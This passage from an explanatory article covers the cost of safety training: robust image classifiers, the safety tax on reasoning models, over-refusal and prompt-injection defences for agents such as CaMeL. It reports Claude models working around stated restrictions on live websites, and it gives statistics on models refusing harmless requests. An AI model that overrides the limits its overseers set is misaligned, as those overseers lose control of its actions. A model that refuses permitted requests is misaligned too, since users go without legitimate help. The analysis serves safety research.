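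They concluded that the trade-off is "not inherent" and blamed the training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

But the proof shows only that a robust classifier exists. The nearest-class rule requires every possible picture of a cat, and a developer has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) examines a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a classifier with perfect clean accuracy. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that these two facts do not guarantee that an algorithm can learn a robust classifier.

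Some attacks also change what a picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people give the original label to only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, because it no longer fits the rest. The study predicts that classifiers will level off near the same figure. This is compatible with the distances Yang and colleagues measured, because a blurred cat can stop looking like a cat without coming close to any particular photograph of a dog. So about ten percentage points of the gap arise because the test lets the attacker cross the true boundary, and better training cannot recover them.

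#### The gap in 2026

Current classifiers are still far from that ceiling. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifiers labelled 82–94% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary reference model. Their accuracy was 27–64% under attacks within the usual limit. The gap between robust and ordinary models remained substantial when both had the same architecture.

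Even so, better methods can improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for classifiers trained on the much larger ImageNet. Two have the same architecture and 87.8 million parameters. The one published in 2022 had a clean accuracy of 75.3% and a robust accuracy of 38.8%, while the one from 2024 reached 79.1% and 53.1%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports a training method that raised both accuracies compared with the methods it builds on. The older classifiers were therefore not at the limit of what is possible, and the newer ones probably aren't either. Reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations by the 2024 estimate, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

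### The safety tax on language models

For language models, the comparable loss is called the *safety tax* or alignment tax. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the training makes it worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

max{0, score before safety training − score after it}.

The tax is the performance a model loses relative to the same model before safety training, so a model that improves has no tax. Early work found such losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

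In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. For their main test, they trained s1.1-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes through 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning about why a request is harmful.

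They then measured the model's average score on three math and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and much less safe. Safety training with DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train first for reasoning and then for safety.

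The paper's own results also include a case where performance fell and safety did not improve. After another model, LIMO-32B, was trained on SafeChain, its score on a science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The lower score therefore cannot be the result of a trade-off between performance and safety.

The individual numbers are also less precise than they look. One of the three tests has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 13% on that test means the model solved 4 problems instead of 12. The measure of harm is crude too. An automatic judge decides which answers are harmful, and Huang and colleagues illustrate a harmful question with a request for a Spanish swear word. If answering that request counts as one failure, the same as giving instructions for a serious crime, the score is a poor measure of how close the model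 is to disaster.

### Safety training that costs less

Four approaches from 2026 reduce the tax. The table gives average scores on tests of general ability. The tests differ from row to row, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Approach | Model | Baseline | With safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rewrites the safety examples in its own words | s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 42.3% to 48.7% |
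| The model writes its own safety examples | Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| The model writes its own safety examples | Qwen3-8B | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| Safety updates avoid harming reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Early training includes examples of well-behaved AI | A new model with 6.9 billion parameters | 49% | 45% to 47% |

The examples used in safety training usually come from a different, stronger model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the examples' unfamiliar style causes much of the damage to reasoning, because it pulls the model being trained away from the way it normally reasons. They had that model rephrase each example before training on it, and discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task.

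With the original examples, the model's reasoning score fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the set. With the rewritten ones, it stayed above 42%, a loss of 9 to 15 points. Safe answers rose from 38% to at least 96% on average, about as much as with the original examples. The further the training moved the model from its usual outputs, the more reasoning ability it lost. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

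**Self-generated examples.** Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used no outside examples. For harmful prompts, they told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, recorded its reasoning and answer, and kept only the responses that a separate safety classifier accepted. For harmless prompts, they recorded the model's ordinary answers. They then trained the model on both kinds of response, without the added instruction.

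Of seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four improved at reasoning and none lost more than one point. On one standard test, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 35% to 9%, but the smallest model's fell only from 68% to 40%, so safety remained incomplete. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a rival method produced far fewer harmful answers than the new one, but it lowered the reasoning score by three points and made the model refuse more harmless requests. Choosing between the best available methods therefore still involves some trade-off between safety and usefulness.

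Lee and colleagues also trained their models on DirectRefusal, but the reasoning score never fell by more than 4.7 points, compared with 31 points for Huang and colleagues. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they used LoRA, which leaves the network's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The models also differed, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the smaller drop.

**Updates that avoid harming reasoning.** Sun and colleagues train a model on safety and reasoning at the same time and correct each step. Let g_s be the direction in which the safety examples push the model's parameters, and g_r the direction in which the reasoning examples push them. If the two conflict, so that their inner product g_s·g_r is negative, the method replaces g_s with

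g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

This removes the part of the safety update that directly opposes reasoning. For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected update is (0, 0.8). The update still makes the model safer, but the step is somewhat smaller. A safety filter uses the same kind of projection with the roles reversed, with the task as the objective and safety as the constraint.

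Sun and colleagues write that the method effectively eliminates the tax, but their proof covers only the first-order effect of each step, so the curvature of the reasoning score can still cause small losses that add up. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell by only 0.7 points, but the score on one programming test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. When they applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while its rate of safe answers on a safety test rose from 94.6% to 98.8%.

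Language models first learn from huge amounts of general text, a stage called pretraining, and developers usually add safety afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) addressed safety during pretraining instead. They trained models from scratch on text that was about 1% invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well.

The models then answered multiple-choice questions about what an AI assistant would do in such situations. The share of misaligned choices, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown, fell from 45% to 9%. On questions the team had not written any documents for, it fell from 40% to 6%. The difference persisted after the usual later training.

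The models lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability. Each version was too expensive to train more than once, so part of that drop may be due to chance. Choosing the right option in a quiz is also much easier than behaving well during a long task, and the models were too weak to be tested realistically on long tasks.

### Over-refusal as a conservative boundary

A model can keep all its mathematical ability and still become less useful by refusing requests that it could safely answer. This *over-refusal* is the counterpart of what a conservative safety filter does when it blocks safe actions near the edge of the safe set along with the unsafe ones.

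In experiments by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B refused 5% of harmless test requests before safety training with DirectRefusal and 84% afterwards. The trained model still gave harmful answers to 44% of the harmful requests in one test. Its boundary was therefore too strict in some places and too loose in others, so moving the whole boundary in either direction would not have fixed both problems.

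Sun and colleagues measured both kinds of error for several versions of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The harmless requests in such tests are written to resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process, so models probably refuse everyday requests less often.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
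| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| New method, without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| New method, with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The new method is clearly better than RealSafe-R1, which is about as safe but refuses nearly three times as many harmless requests. But the last two rows show a trade-off within the method. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data more than halved over-refusal, while unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 1.0% to 3.9%.

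Which version is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage unsafe answers do. If a model receives 100 harmless look-alikes for every harmful request, the added examples prevent about 25 unnecessary refusals and cause about 0.03 more unsafe answers. The developer should add them unless one unsafe answer is worse than roughly 860 unnecessary refusals. As with the delivery robot, the developer sets the penalty for failure, and one who worries about mass-casualty weapons may set it far above 860 refusals.

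Sun and colleagues' definition of the safety tax doesn't include the loss from refusing harmless requests. By their measure, the 7-billion-parameter model has a safety tax of 0.7 points, although it refuses almost five times as many harmless requests as before.

#### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request in full or refuse it. This works badly for *dual-use* questions, which both legitimate users and attackers ask. A virology student may need only an overview that is safe to give, but the model has to choose between full detail and refusal.

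OpenAI therefore changed what it rewards. In the method that Yuan and colleagues call *safe completions*, one model scores the answer's safety s from 0 to 1 according to OpenAI's written policy, and another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward is

h × s.

A fully detailed but dangerous answer gets no reward because s is zero. A bare refusal is safe but gets little because h is low. An overview without the dangerous details, or a refusal that includes reasons and alternatives, can score well on both. This encourages the most useful answer within the safety boundary.

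The team compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 real requests related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which version had written each answer. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest.

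GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained this way, also beat o3 on safety and helpfulness, though the two models differ in many other respects. Its failures tended to be less serious. An automatic grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results show that refusal training had left room for improvement on both measures, so its losses were not necessary for safety. Safe completions still withhold details from users who have a legitimate need for them, and the comparison can't show how much helpfulness is lost this way because it doesn't include a model that answers everything. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the automatic graders found slightly more unsafe answers from the new version in one category, malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

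The reward isn't a hard constraint either. The policy graders give borderline answers intermediate safety scores. A complete answer with s = 0.7 and h = 1 earns 0.7, while a perfectly safe overview with h = 0.6 earns 0.6, so a model that maximises this reward would choose the borderline answer. The problem is worse when a grader wrongly gives a dangerous answer a high score, and both training and attackers select for such errors, as in the optimizer's curse. The reviewers still rated about one answer in ten unsafe.

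*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the model's decision about when to refuse and steers only the content of the refusal, so that the user gets an explanation and safer alternatives.

### Security and usefulness in AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to take actions such as sending emails, running programs or making payments. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Training can make this less likely, but an attacker can keep trying until one version of the instructions works.

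Some defences instead restrict what the agent can do, whatever the model decides. A well-known one is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work among three components:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts data from it, such as a date or an address, but has no access to tools.
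3. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before any tool acts on it.

If a user asks the agent to send a report to a colleague, a hidden instruction in an email cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. The instruction might still corrupt the address that the second model extracts, but a rule that confidential files can go only to trusted recipients would then block the message. This design resembles the Simplex architecture, in which the safety argument doesn't depend on the performance controller.

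On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

CaMeL's guarantee covers how data and commands flow through the agent, which software can check exactly. Some things a user might call harm fall outside it. For example, an email with false claims can still lead to a misleading summary, because the agent takes no forbidden action. CaMeL gets a hard constraint by replacing the vague boundary of harm with a narrower, enforceable one, so its protection depends on how well someone writes the rules.

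#### A stated limit is not an enforced one

Many limits on agents exist only as instructions. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

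The report shows that a model can understand a task well enough to pursue it and still treat a restriction as an obstacle. If an agent's objective rewards finishing the task, a restriction it can get around becomes another problem to solve. The report does not show how often models ignore limits, because it covers incidents in which something had already gone wrong.

In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limits an agent even if it ignores instructions, as long as it cannot restore the connection. Auto GCAS similarly succeeded in the F-16 where warnings had failed. However, removing the connection is a conservative measure that also blocks every harmless use of the internet, so the evaluations can no longer test how the models behave on live websites. A more permissive filter would have to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones,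 which again raises the problem of how to measure harm.

### Which losses are inherent?

Suppose 100 people send a model exactly the same question. Of these, 95 need a detailed answer for legitimate work, and five would use it to hurt someone. A model that sees only the text must treat them all alike. It can choose at random which requests to answer, but if it helps 60% of the legitimate users, it also helps 60% of the attackers on average. No training method can change this, because the input doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups. The conflict in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues has the same source, since an attack there makes cases from different classes look alike.

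A developer can reduce this loss by obtaining more information, for example by verifying that a user works in a laboratory. Safe completions also reduce it, because they serve everyone who needs only the harmless part of the answer. The remaining loss falls on legitimate users who need the dangerous part and cannot prove who they are.

The loss of mathematical ability looks different. An algebra problem doesn't resemble a request for a weapon, so a model can in principle solve the problem and refuse the request. Safety training lowered reasoning scores by 31 points in one experiment and raised them by more than three in another, so most of the loss appears to come from the training method. It is less certain that the last point or so can be eliminated, especially for the largest models, which few researchers can afford to retrain.

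For agents, some loss of usefulness is inherent in guaranteeing security. A user might ask an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a colleague's email. An agent that plans without reading the email cannot do this, and one that follows instructions in the email is open to prompt injection. The user can restore security by reading the list and approving each task, but this takes time that the agent was supposed to save.
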